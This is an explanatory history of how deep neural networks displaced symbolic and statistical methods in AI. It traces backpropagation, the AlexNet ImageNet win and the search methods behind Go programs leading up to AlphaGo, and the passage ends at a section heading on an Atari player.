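# How deep learning on neural networks came to dominate AI, and the part AlphaGo played

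## Neural networks, deep learning and the methods they replaced

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do tasks that people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or choosing a move in a board game. Nearly all leading AI systems today, including the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers set by fitting the function to large amounts of data. In 2010 most AI researchers used other methods. The events usually used to mark the change are the victory of AlexNet, a neural network, in a 2012 image-recognition contest and the victories of AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, over professional players of the board game Go in 2015 and 2016.

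Neural networks are one kind of machine learning. In ordinary programming, as François Chollet explains in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), a person writes rules and the computer applies them to data to produce answers. In machine learning, the computer starts with data and the matching answers and finds rules that connect them. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers.

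### How a neural network learns

The smallest part of a neural network is a unit. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. In 1943 the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed the earliest version as a model of brain cells. Their function was a threshold: the unit gave 1 if the sum was high enough and 0 otherwise. A common modern function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's graph can't be a straight line, because any stack of units would then reduce to one weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing.

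A layer is a row of units that work on the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. Names such as "neural network" come from biology, but Chollet warns against taking them literally, since there is no evidence that the brain uses anything like the training methods of deep learning.

Training begins with random weights, so the network's first outputs are useless. A loss function measures how far each output is from the right answer. The computer then calculates the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. In a method called gradient descent, it moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the slopes. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, reusing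 the slopes from each layer to compute those for the layer before it.

A network with two weights is enough to show one training step. It has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit multiplies the input by w₁ and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the hidden unit's value times w₂. Suppose an input of 2 should give an output of 2, and the weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5.

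- Forward pass: the hidden value is 1 × 2 = 2 and the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. With the squared error as the loss, the loss is (1 − 2)² = 1.
- Slope at the output: 2 × (1 − 2) = −2. The minus sign means that a higher output would lower the loss.
- Slope for w₂: the output is w₂ times the hidden value, which is 2, so the slope is −2 × 2 = −4.
- Slope for w₁: the slope at the hidden value is −2 × w₂ = −1. The hidden value is w₁ times the input, which is 2, so the slope for w₁ is −1 × 2 = −2.
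- Update: with a step size of 0.05, w₂ rises by 0.05 × 4 to 0.7 and w₁ rises by 0.05 × 2 to 1.1.

The output is now 1.1 × 2 × 0.7 = 1.54, and the loss has fallen from 1 to about 0.21. A step size of 0.5 would have been too large, because the same slopes would have moved the weights to 2 and 2.5, the output to 10 and the loss to 64. Real training repeats the small step over many examples, with millions of weights or more. Backpropagation makes this practical because one backward pass computes every slope and takes roughly as much computation as running the network two more times.

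The same toy network has a defect that later badly hurt the reputation of neural networks among mathematically minded researchers. If w₁ had started at −1, the hidden value and the output would both have been zero, and the loss would have been 4. Both slopes would also have been zero, so gradient descent would never have changed the weights, even though any positive pair whose product is 1 would have been perfect. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so every downhill path ends at the lowest level. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so training is not guaranteed to end at the best weights.

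The same kind of network can be trained with error signals from different sources. In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer, such as a photograph that people have labelled "dog" or "cat", and the loss compares the network's output with that label. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right answers. The system acts and receives rewards, such as a point for winning a game, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. This is usually harder, because a single win or loss at the end of a long game gives little information about which moves contributed to it. Chatbots are first trained with a variant of supervised learning in which the network predicts the next word in a text and the label is the word that actually comes next.

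### What reliance on neural networks means

AI now relies on neural networks in the sense that a trained network turns a system's raw input into a judgment. The network's weights replace the rules or measurements that specialists wrote for older programs. Other parts of the system may not be networks. AlphaGo paired its networks with a search through possible moves, and chatbots run ordinary software as a tool.

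According to Chollet, the main practical difference between deep learning and older learning methods is where their features come from. Features are the measurements of the input that a program uses to make its decision. Older methods transformed the data only once or twice, so people had to design good features first. For handwritten digits, one feature might be the number of closed loops, which distinguishes a 6 from an 8. A deep network learns its features layer by layer, in the same training run in which it learns to make the final decision.

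Deep learning uses neural networks almost by definition, but a model could in principle be deep without them. In *Deep Forest*, Zhou and Feng (2017) suspected that deep networks succeed because they process data in successive layers, create new features along the way, and have enough capacity to absorb large amounts of data. They built a model with all three properties out of decision trees. A decision tree sorts an item by a series of simple questions about it, and a forest averages the predictions of many trees. In their illustration, each layer holds four forests. With three classes to choose from, each forest gives three estimated probabilities, and the next layer uses those twelve numbers together with the original data. Training adds layers until accuracy on held-back examples stops improving. It does not use backpropagation, because trees have no smooth slopes for that method to follow.

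The method worked well in Zhou and Feng's tests, mostly with the same default settings, and *Network Threat Detection* (2025) still applies it to detecting attacks on computer networks. But none of the leading AI systems runs on it, so for practical purposes "deep learning" and "neural networks" mean the same thing. Explaining why AI relies on neural networks therefore means explaining how it came to rely on deep learning, and that depends on what other methods were available.

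### Rules, search and statistics

The oldest rival is symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them with hand-written rules and logic. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who helped launch the field at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, belonged to this school. According to *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), they intended the name "artificial intelligence" partly as a break with the brain-inspired machines of the preceding decade. For about thirty years, most experts expected that enough rules would produce human-level intelligence. Chollet notes that until the 1980s most AI textbooks did not mention learning.

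Symbolic AI reached its commercial peak with expert systems. According to Chollet, companies were spending over $1 billion a year on them around 1985. An expert system combines if-then rules, taken from interviews with specialists, with an inference engine, a general program that decides which rules to apply and in what order. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, had 600 rules. XCON helped customers of the computer maker DEC configure their machines. An expert system needs no training data, and it can justify a conclusion by listing the rules that led to it, which neural networks still cannot do comparably.

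Rule-based systems failed in cases their rules did not cover. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) retells the case of a medical system that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive organs, because nobody had written down the connection between sex and those diseases. People had to enter every such connection by hand, and each new rule could interact with all the earlier ones. For tasks like vision or speech, which people perform without being able to explain how, there was often no good rule to enter.

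Chess suited hand-written knowledge much better. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined such knowledge with an enormous search. It tried out moves, replies and replies to those replies, scored each resulting position, and then worked backwards through the tree of moves, assuming that each side would pick the line best for itself. Its designers wrote the scoring formula, trying to include every consideration they could find in chess books and adding terms to cover the known weaknesses of chess computers.

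A technique called alpha-beta search saved much of this work. Suppose that one move leads to a score of at least +1 whatever the opponent does, and that a second move allows a reply leading to −2. The second move is already worse, so the machine can skip the other replies to it. Even with this saving, Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second on average, using 480 special-purpose chess chips spread over a 30-node supercomputer. Its predecessor Deep Thought, the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, had managed about 700,000 per second in 1988. Much of the gain in strength came from speed. The designers still had to supply the chess knowledge, none of which would have helped with interpreting a photograph or even playing another board game.

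The third group of rivals did learn from data, and in several fields it displaced hand-written rules long before deep learning did. In the 1970s a speech-recognition group at IBM under Fred Jelinek gave up on encoding linguistic knowledge and instead used a hidden Markov model to guess the word a speaker meant from the probability that one word follows another. The group needed a lot of text to estimate those probabilities. According to *Between the Booms*, a history of AI's lean years in Communications of the ACM, the largest part, about 100 million words, came from legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. In 1987 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest between a model of this kind and a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. Koch and Peterson report that the statistical model won narrowly, to general surprise, and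 won decisively in a larger contest the next year.

AI changed its methods twice. From the late 1980s on, learning from data replaced hand-written rules across much of the field. In the 2010s, deep neural networks replaced the other ways of learning from data. People who describe the recent history as the defeat of symbolic AI conflate the two changes, because by 2010 the leading methods in most of machine learning were already statistical, very often support vector machines.

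A support vector machine sorts items into two classes. Each item is a list of measurements, treated as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement. Training finds the flat boundary that separates the two classes with the widest possible gap on either side. Only the points nearest to the boundary, the support vectors, determine where it lies. Often no flat boundary can separate the classes, so the method uses a kernel, a formula for how similar two items are. This has the same effect as moving the points into a space with many more dimensions, where a flat boundary may exist. The loss remains convex even with a kernel, so training with the same data and settings gives the same answer each time, and that answer is the best one available to the method.

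This was close to ideal for researchers who cared about proofs, and the method also did very well on the small datasets of the 1990s. Its users no longer wrote the rules themselves, but they still had to use their judgment to choose the kernel and which measurements to use as features.

### Three waves of interest

Writing in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer-vision researcher who was once a sceptic counts three waves of interest in neural networks, in the 1950s, 1980s and 2010s. The first began with the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who devised the Perceptron in 1957 and then built it in hardware. The machine had a crude 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. When it classified an image correctly, nothing changed; when it made a mistake, it shifted its weights to correct for it. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, note that a theorem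 soon supported this learning rule by showing that if some weighted sum of the pixels can separate the two classes perfectly, the rule finds one after a limited number of mistakes. The publicity claimed far more, with the *New York Times* reporting after a 1958 press conference that the US Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

The weak point of that theorem was its "if" condition. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about what such machines could not do. Its best-known example is XOR, which means "one or the other but not both". To compute XOR, a single threshold unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, must not fire when both are 0, so its threshold cannot be negative. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the weights also exceeds the threshold, and the unit wrongly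 fires when both inputs are 1, so no choice of weights can compute XOR.

A network with one hidden layer can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One hidden unit fires if at least one input is 1, another fires only if both are, and the output unit fires when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert's proof therefore applied only to single-layer machines. Researchers had already experimented with deeper ones in the 1960s, but they lacked a good general way to train the hidden weights.

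Funding for neural networks nevertheless dried up after the book, according to the Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). The proof was probably not the only cause. According to Cardon and colleagues, the symbolic groups at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI money that DARPA (then ARPA) and the Air Force granted between 1964 and 1974, so Minsky and Papert's argument was also about funding. Rosenblatt died in 1971. In the same years, the symbolic groups failed to deliver on their promises and lost funding too, in a period known as the first AI winter. By the 1980s, neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks.

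David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams supplied the missing training method in 1986, when they showed that backpropagation could train networks with hidden layers to do tasks that are impossible without them. Others had already worked out the mathematics, including Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and Paul Werbos in 1974. In the Nobel Committee for Physics' judgment, the 1986 paper's main contribution was to demonstrate that the method worked, though it also explained what the hidden units were doing. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun and colleagues later trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across a whole image, to read handwritten digits. From 1996, commercial machines used the technology to read bank cheques.

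The second wave then faded too. Networks with many layers proved very hard to train, and the worked example above suggests one reason. Backpropagation multiplies slopes together as it moves back through the layers. The S-shaped function that many units used in those years has a slope of at most a quarter, so after ten layers the signal could shrink by a factor of about a million unless large weights made up for it, and the early layers hardly learned. Koch and Peterson also cite how slow training was on the processors of the day and how much trial and error was needed to get acceptable results.

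Support vector machines appeared in 1992 and had none of these problems. With the modest datasets then available, the main learning methods reached similar accuracy, so researchers could choose between them by elegance, and neural networks were considered much less elegant. French researchers told Cardon and colleagues in interviews that reviewers repeatedly objected to papers on neural networks because the networks are not convex. Cardon and colleagues also found that citations of work on neural networks overtook citations of work on symbolic AI in the mid-1990s. This can mislead, because symbolic AI was by then in collapse and neural networks were losing ground to newer methods within machine learning.

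The low point lasted from about 1995 to 2007. A few groups kept working on neural networks, mainly those around Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano. The first three had almost no outside support except from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Researchers joked that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances at NIPS, a conference founded in 1987 for work on neural networks. In Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a former graduate student recalls an AI course at Princeton in the autumn of 2008 whose lecture and textbook gave the impression that neural networks were a backwater.

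The remaining groups had an answer to each complaint, but outsiders did not yet accept these answers. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues got round the training problem by fitting the layers one at a time to unlabelled data, which gave backpropagation a sensible starting point. LeCun addressed the theoretical objection in a 2007 talk, "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?". He presented results in which neural networks beat support vector machines, and argued that researchers' attachment to theoretical guarantees was keeping them from better methods. When critics complained that his deep networks did no better than other methods, he replied that the datasets were too small to show the difference.

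That last reply turned out to be the important one, but in 2010 it was still a promise, and doubt was reasonable. Neural networks had disappointed twice, their training came with no guarantee, and one researcher who spoke to Cardon and colleagues thought only five laboratories in the world could make deep ones work. The networks had produced no striking results on the image benchmarks that computer-vision researchers cared about, while specialists had achieved them with hand-made features refined over years.

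Favourable evidence had begun to appear elsewhere. In 2009 Hinton and two students took a neural network to Microsoft and within months matched a speech-recognition system that the company had developed for over a decade. Schmidhuber, in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, disputes the usual story that the mainstream had forsaken convolutional networks until 2012. He cites a 2011 contest on recognising traffic signs, in which a group of these networks running on graphics chips did twice as well as people and three times as well as the nearest rival program. He is right that the method was winning contests before AlexNet, but this is weaker evidence of what most researchers thought. The former sceptic in Communications of the ACM confirms that before 2012 mainstream computer-vision researchers did not think neural networks could compete with their own hand-designed features.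 He had told Hinton that persuading them would take results on the real-world datasets they used.

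## AlexNet, 2012: the image contest that converted machine-learning researchers

ImageNet, the photo collection that changed computer-vision researchers' minds about neural networks, began as an unrelated project. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a new professor at Princeton, set out to collect labelled pictures of nearly every kind of object people encounter. She took about 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words. According to Understanding AI, Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that hired undergraduates would take more than 18 years to find and label the pictures. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years, with three people checking each of 14 million images. Colleagues doubted that existing learning methods could use so much data. In 2009 Li published ImageNet at a conference, which gave it a poster rather than a talk.

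Li's group started an annual contest in 2010 to attract attention. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its rules and first five years. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then labelled a separate set of test photographs whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. The older standard contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and about 20,000 images.

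Each photograph carried only one label, although many showed several objects. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, so a program that answered "apple" would not be wrong. The organisers therefore allowed five answers per picture and counted a mistake only when none of them matched the official label. A program's top-5 error is the share of test pictures it gets wrong under this rule. Five random guesses per picture would give an error of 99.5%, which one entry scored in 2014. The organisers found that stricter measures put the entries in the same order.

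Support vector machines won the first two contests, with errors of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. They used hand-designed features, such as summaries of the directions of edges around a point. After the second contest Li began to wonder whether the critics of ImageNet had been right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, and won with an error of 15.3%. The runner-up's error was 26.2%.

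The winning error rate of 15.3% came from combining the predictions of seven networks. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reports that a single network had an error of 18.2%, and that averaging five similar ones reduced it to 16.4%. The team reached 15.3% by adding two networks that they had first trained on all of ImageNet, about 15 million pictures. The single network would still have won by eight percentage points, and the runner-up had also averaged several classifiers.

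### How AlexNet worked

AlexNet takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. It has eight layers with weights, and the first five are convolutional. The last three are fully connected, which means that every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The final layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network has about 60 million weights.

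Convolution keeps the number of weights manageable. The first layer has 96 pattern detectors, each of which covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours and so needs 363 weights. The network applies each detector with the same weights at 3,025 positions across the picture, so the layer produces 290,400 outputs with only about 35,000 weights. If every output had its own weight for every number in the picture, the layer would need about 44 billion. Sharing the weights makes sense because an edge or a patch of fur looks much the same wherever it appears. After training, many of the first-layer detectors responded to edges at particular angles and others to blobs of colour, although nobody had specified either.

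Each convolutional layer held at most 1% of the weights, yet removing any one of them made the results worse. Removing a middle layer made the network's first answer wrong about 2 percentage points more often. This was direct evidence that depth mattered, which sceptics of deep networks had long doubted.

Rectified units, which turn negative sums into zero, made training faster. Their slope is 1 whenever the input is positive, while the slope of the older S-shaped units is almost zero when the input is large. In a test on smaller pictures, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than the same network with S-shaped units. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise.

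Dropout reduced overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and then fails on new ones. The risk was serious because the team had to set 60 million weights from 1.2 million labels. Each label picked one category out of 1,000, which conveys about 10 bits of information, so the labels supplied only about 12 million bits in total. Dropout switches off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half, choosing afresh each time the network processes a training picture. Since any of the other units may be off, each one has to learn something that is useful in many combinations. After training, all the units stay on and their outputs are halved, which roughly averages the predictions of a huge number of different networks. Dropout about doubled the number of training steps needed.

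The team also enlarged the training set by cutting random squares of 224 by 224 pixels from each stored 256-by-256 picture and flipping some of them left to right. This gave 2,048 slightly different versions of every photograph. The network overfitted substantially when the team left out either dropout or these extra versions.

### Why the data and the graphics cards mattered

Much of this design was old. A document-reading network that Yann LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights. AlexNet had one more layer and a thousand times as many weights. Training it took far more labelled pictures than earlier datasets held and far more arithmetic than earlier computers could do in a reasonable time.

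Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* estimates how much arithmetic. One run of the network on one picture takes about a billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, which makes 2 billion operations. Backpropagation costs about twice as much again, for a total of 6 billion. The team went through the 1.2 million training pictures about 90 times:

6 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations

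Training AlexNet took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which people normally bought for video games. Such cards suit neural networks because they do many small calculations at once, and since 2006 Nvidia's CUDA software had let programmers use them for more than graphics. The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so Krizhevsky split it across two.

An ordinary processor of the time could do about 0.2 trillion operations per second and would have needed more than five weeks, even at top speed. Understanding AI says the cards were hundreds of times faster, but their listed speed of 1.6 trillion operations per second each suggests that the pair was about 16 times faster. Even that helped a great deal, because the team had to train many versions of a network to find settings that worked.

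Neither the photographs nor graphics cards would have been enough to win the contest on their own. Teams using support vector machines had the same photographs in 2010 and 2011 but improved only slightly. A group from the University of Amsterdam trained a support vector machine on a graphics card and won the 2011 contest for locating an object within a picture, with an error of 42.5%. AlexNet's error on that task a year later was 34.2%. Koch and Peterson argue that other methods could not make as much use of graphics cards or larger datasets.

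The Toronto team saw their result in much the same way. Their network had improved whenever they enlarged it or trained it longer, and they expected more gains simply from waiting for faster cards and bigger datasets. They also left out the layer-by-layer preparation on unlabelled data that Hinton's group had introduced in 2006. With enough labelled pictures and computing power, a deep network could learn from random starting weights after all. In an epilogue to a 2017 reprint of the paper, they called Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

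### How quickly vision researchers switched

Krizhevsky presented the result at a computer-vision conference in Florence in October 2012. LeCun stood up afterwards and called it a turning point in the history of the field. Others in the audience were impressed but asked whether different groups could reproduce the result and whether the method would work for tasks beyond naming the main object in a picture.

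The 2013 contest had 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. In 2014, almost all of the 36 teams used them. The figures below come from Russakovsky and colleagues' paper, except the 2015 figure, which comes from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
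|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | Convolutional networks | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | Convolutional network | 3.57% |

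The 2012 and 2013 figures leave out entries that used extra training pictures. A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the same task, so by the end of 2015 the best network made fewer errors than people did on this set of photographs and labels.

Teams that had lost to AlexNet were among the converts. In 2012 Oxford's Visual Geometry Group entered a system that combined hand-designed features with a support vector machine and had an error of 27.0%. Two years later the group came second with convolutional networks of up to 19 layers and an error of 7.3%.

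The second question took slightly longer to answer. From 2013 the contest included a harder task, finding every object in a picture and marking its position. The first winner, from Amsterdam, still relied mainly on hand-designed features and used a network only to rescore the results. Its average precision was 22.6%. Google won in 2014 with 43.9%, using a convolutional network and some outside training data.

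### Speech, translation and the technology companies

Speech recognition had begun moving to deep learning before AlexNet, with the work of Hinton and his students at Microsoft, so the ImageNet contest can't have caused the change there. Faster chips and more data helped in both fields. In *Springtime for AI* (Scientific American, June 2016), Yoshua Bengio dates the first speech products based on deep learning to 2012 and gives the phone assistant Google Now as an example.

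Progress on language came later. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google showed that a network could learn useful relations between words by predicting words in ordinary text, without human labelling. For translation, researchers used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time while retaining information from earlier words. One network reads the whole sentence, and a second uses the result to produce the translation. Bengio describes this method in his article, but the consumer products he names are for speech and photographs, so translation seems to have been less advanced than either when AlphaGo appeared.

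Companies invested in deep learning before all these fields had matured. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company solely to sell it, and within months Google bought it for $44 million. Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start an AI laboratory. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, two years before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, so Google's commitment to deep learning came before AlphaGo and helped pay for it. That commitment also began before AlexNet, since Google had founded its own deep-learning group, Google Brain, in 2011. By mid-2016, according to Bengio, many of the professors who specialised in deep learning had left for industry, and by some counts most of them had.

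### Benchmarks and the narrowing of the field

Machine-learning researchers had resisted neural networks for 15 years, but much of that resistance disappeared in about two years. Koch and Peterson attribute this speed to benchmarks. A benchmark is a shared task with a shared dataset and a single score, usually accuracy. DARPA adopted the idea in the mid-1980s, when it had little money for speech recognition and wanted to see immediately what its grants were buying. It also required competitors to share their methods, so the losers could learn from the winner.

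Researchers can judge a method by how well they understand it, how much data it needs and what they can prove about it, as well as by its accuracy. Machine-learning papers used to include learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method could earn credit for learning from little data. Benchmark tables compare only final accuracy. Around the time of AlexNet, the leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. That objection was defensible as a matter of scientific taste, but it had no bearing on who won the ImageNet contest, and a gap of ten percentage points was hard to dismiss.

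Neural networks had already won the 2011 traffic-sign contest by a wide margin, but most vision researchers were not persuaded. ImageNet had a thousand categories of everyday photographs and was much closer to the problem they thought they were working on.

In Koch and Peterson's account, the same scoring system then narrowed the field. If a paper needs the best score to get published, the safest project is to improve the current best method a little. After 2012 this method was nearly always a deep network, and the most dependable improvement was to make the network bigger and give it more data. Google and Facebook had the most data and computing power, and little reason to look for a different approach. A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that deep networks in turn make the field depend even more on benchmarks, because they are hard to interpret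 and so leave reviewers with less to judge apart from the score.

As evidence, they estimate how many papers appeared on each family of methods from 1993 to 2018. Papers on neural networks surged in 2013, while the number on other methods stayed roughly level. Because the field was growing fast, the other methods' share shrank, but people did not stop working on them. Benchmarks also can't be the whole explanation. They had shaped machine learning since the late 1980s, and for most of that time several methods flourished side by side because their scores were similar. The field began to narrow only when one method pulled far ahead. Benchmarks seem instead to have magnified the advantage that data and graphics cards had given neural networks.

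Researchers disagreed about whether the field had lost anything. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) for earlier work on training support vector machines efficiently. In their speech they compared deep learning to alchemy, because its practitioners could not explain why their methods worked. LeCun answered that avoiding a better method because it lacked a theory was like looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is good there. Koch and Peterson do not think anyone can determine whether a narrow field produces better knowledge.

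### What individual researchers did

The growth of a new conference suggests that interest in deep learning spread beyond the image specialists who entered the contest. In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as a venue for deep learning. Within a few years it ranked with machine learning's two leading conferences, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), both dating from the 1980s.

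In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) compared how often each topic appeared in the same year at the new conference, ICLR, and at the two older ones, NeurIPS and ICML. They used the ten most distinctive keywords from each paper's abstract. The differences shrank from 2013 to 2022. The 50 topics that had been most typical of ICLR became steadily more common at NeurIPS and ICML.

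They also followed 5,359 researchers who had published at least one paper at NeurIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012. For each year up to 2022, they used a language model that compares the meaning of titles and abstracts to score how similar a researcher's new papers were to that person's earlier ones. The average score was 41 on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured influence by ranking each paper by citations among all the papers from the same conference and year. Their statistical model compares researchers with themselves in other years and adjusts for the number and standing of their co-authors.

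Before 2013, staying close to earlier work had no detectable connection with citations. From 2013 on, being 10 points more similar to earlier work was associated with a citation rank 1.77 percentile points lower, but also with about 0.28 more papers a year. Researchers who had recently published a lot changed direction less, as did long-standing teams. This may have been sensible, since learning new methods takes time and they had the most output to lose.

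The citation penalty is modest, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on output. About a fifth of the penalty reflects the popularity of the topics. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the more persistent researcher in each pair published about 0.84 more papers a year, but the difference in citations could have been due to chance. The similarity score also reflects any change of subject, not just a move towards deep learning, and someone who had worked on neural networks all along would count as persistent.

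The number of researchers in the study's group who published at the two older conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Part of the fall comes from how the study defined the group rather than from researchers leaving, because the group gained new members every year until 2012 and none afterwards.

Bao and colleagues' year-by-year estimates put the penalty close to zero from 2013 to 2015. It grew only later and was largest in 2022. When DeepMind announced AlphaGo in January 2016, a machine-learning researcher could still keep to older subjects without a visible loss of citations. But in image recognition, almost every team in the main contest had already switched to deep learning by 2014.

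## AlphaGo, 2015: how the program combined neural networks with search

By 2014 almost every team in the ImageNet contest had switched to convolutional networks, but the strongest Go programs still did not use neural networks. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat a professional player. It kept the older programs' search method, which dated from 2006, and added two deep networks to it. DeepMind tested versions of AlphaGo with parts removed, which makes it possible to estimate how much of its strength came from the networks.

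### Why Go resisted search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. White receives a few extra points, called komi, because Black moves first. Amateurs start at kyu ranks and progress to dan ranks, and professionals have a separate dan scale.

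Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo in Nature, give Go about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. Their figures for chess are 35 and 80. The number of possible games is roughly the number of moves per position raised to the power of the game's length:

chess: 35⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹²³  
Go: 250¹⁵⁰ ≈ 10³⁶⁰

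No computer could search every possible line of play in chess or Go. Deep Blue looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a hand-written formula. Without shortcuts, looking another pair of moves ahead multiplies the number of positions by 62,500 in Go, compared with about 1,200 in chess.

The formula for judging positions was at least as big a problem. In chess, counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) points out that counting stones gives almost no idea in Go. One player may hold more territory while the other has a stronger strategic position, and a stone from the opening can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly and colleagues, 2012), the best hand-written formulas judged positions about as well as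 a beginner.

Before 2006, programs played Go at a weak kyu level even on a 9-by-9 board, where there are far fewer moves. This suggests that the size of the search tree was not the only difficulty. Many researchers concluded that nobody could write or learn a good scoring formula for Go.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Programs avoided the problem of scoring unfinished positions by playing the game out to the end with fast, partly random moves, since a finished game is easy to score. One such playout, called a rollout, is weak evidence of how good a position is, but the average of many rollouts helps distinguish positions where most reasonable continuations win from positions where few do.

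Coulom (2006), in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, combined rollouts with a search tree that grows towards the better moves. Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone used the method to win the 9-by-9 tournament at the 11th Computer Olympiad. Monte Carlo tree search repeats four steps thousands of times for each move:

1. Start at the current position and move down the tree, always taking the move with the highest score.
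2. On reaching the edge of the tree, play a rollout to the end of the game.
3. Add the result to the running totals of every move on the path.
4. Add the first position outside the tree to the tree.

The score has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the program has hardly tried. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a standard formula in 2006:

W/N + C·√(ln N_total / N)

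N is the number of times the program has tried the move, W is the number of wins that followed, and N_total counts all tries from the same position. The constant C sets how much the program explores. A good move that lost its first few rollouts will eventually be tried again, because its second term grows while the program tries other moves. With a large enough C and enough simulations, the search will settle on the best move, but this can take impractically long.

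Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* how strange it seemed to games researchers that the new method deliberately skipped moves. Since the 1950s they had learned that a program must check every move, because one that looks harmless can hide an attack. In Go, skipping moves worked much better.

Before 2006 the strongest programs ranked at 6 kyu on KGS, a Go server. By 2012 the program Zen had reached 4 dan, in the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players. On the small board, the program Fuego beat the leading professional Zhou Junxun in 2009. On the full board, professionals lost only when they gave the program a large head start. The professional Aoba Kaori lost to Crazy Stone in 2008 after giving it seven extra stones, and to Zen in 2010 after giving it six.

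Much of the later progress came from adding Go knowledge so that the search spent less time on bad moves. This knowledge was mostly small patterns of stones, with weights that programmers chose by hand or fitted to expert games. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reports a widespread belief that such knowledge had become the main bottleneck. By 2015 the best programs ranked 6 dan on KGS, still an amateur rank.

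### The Atari player

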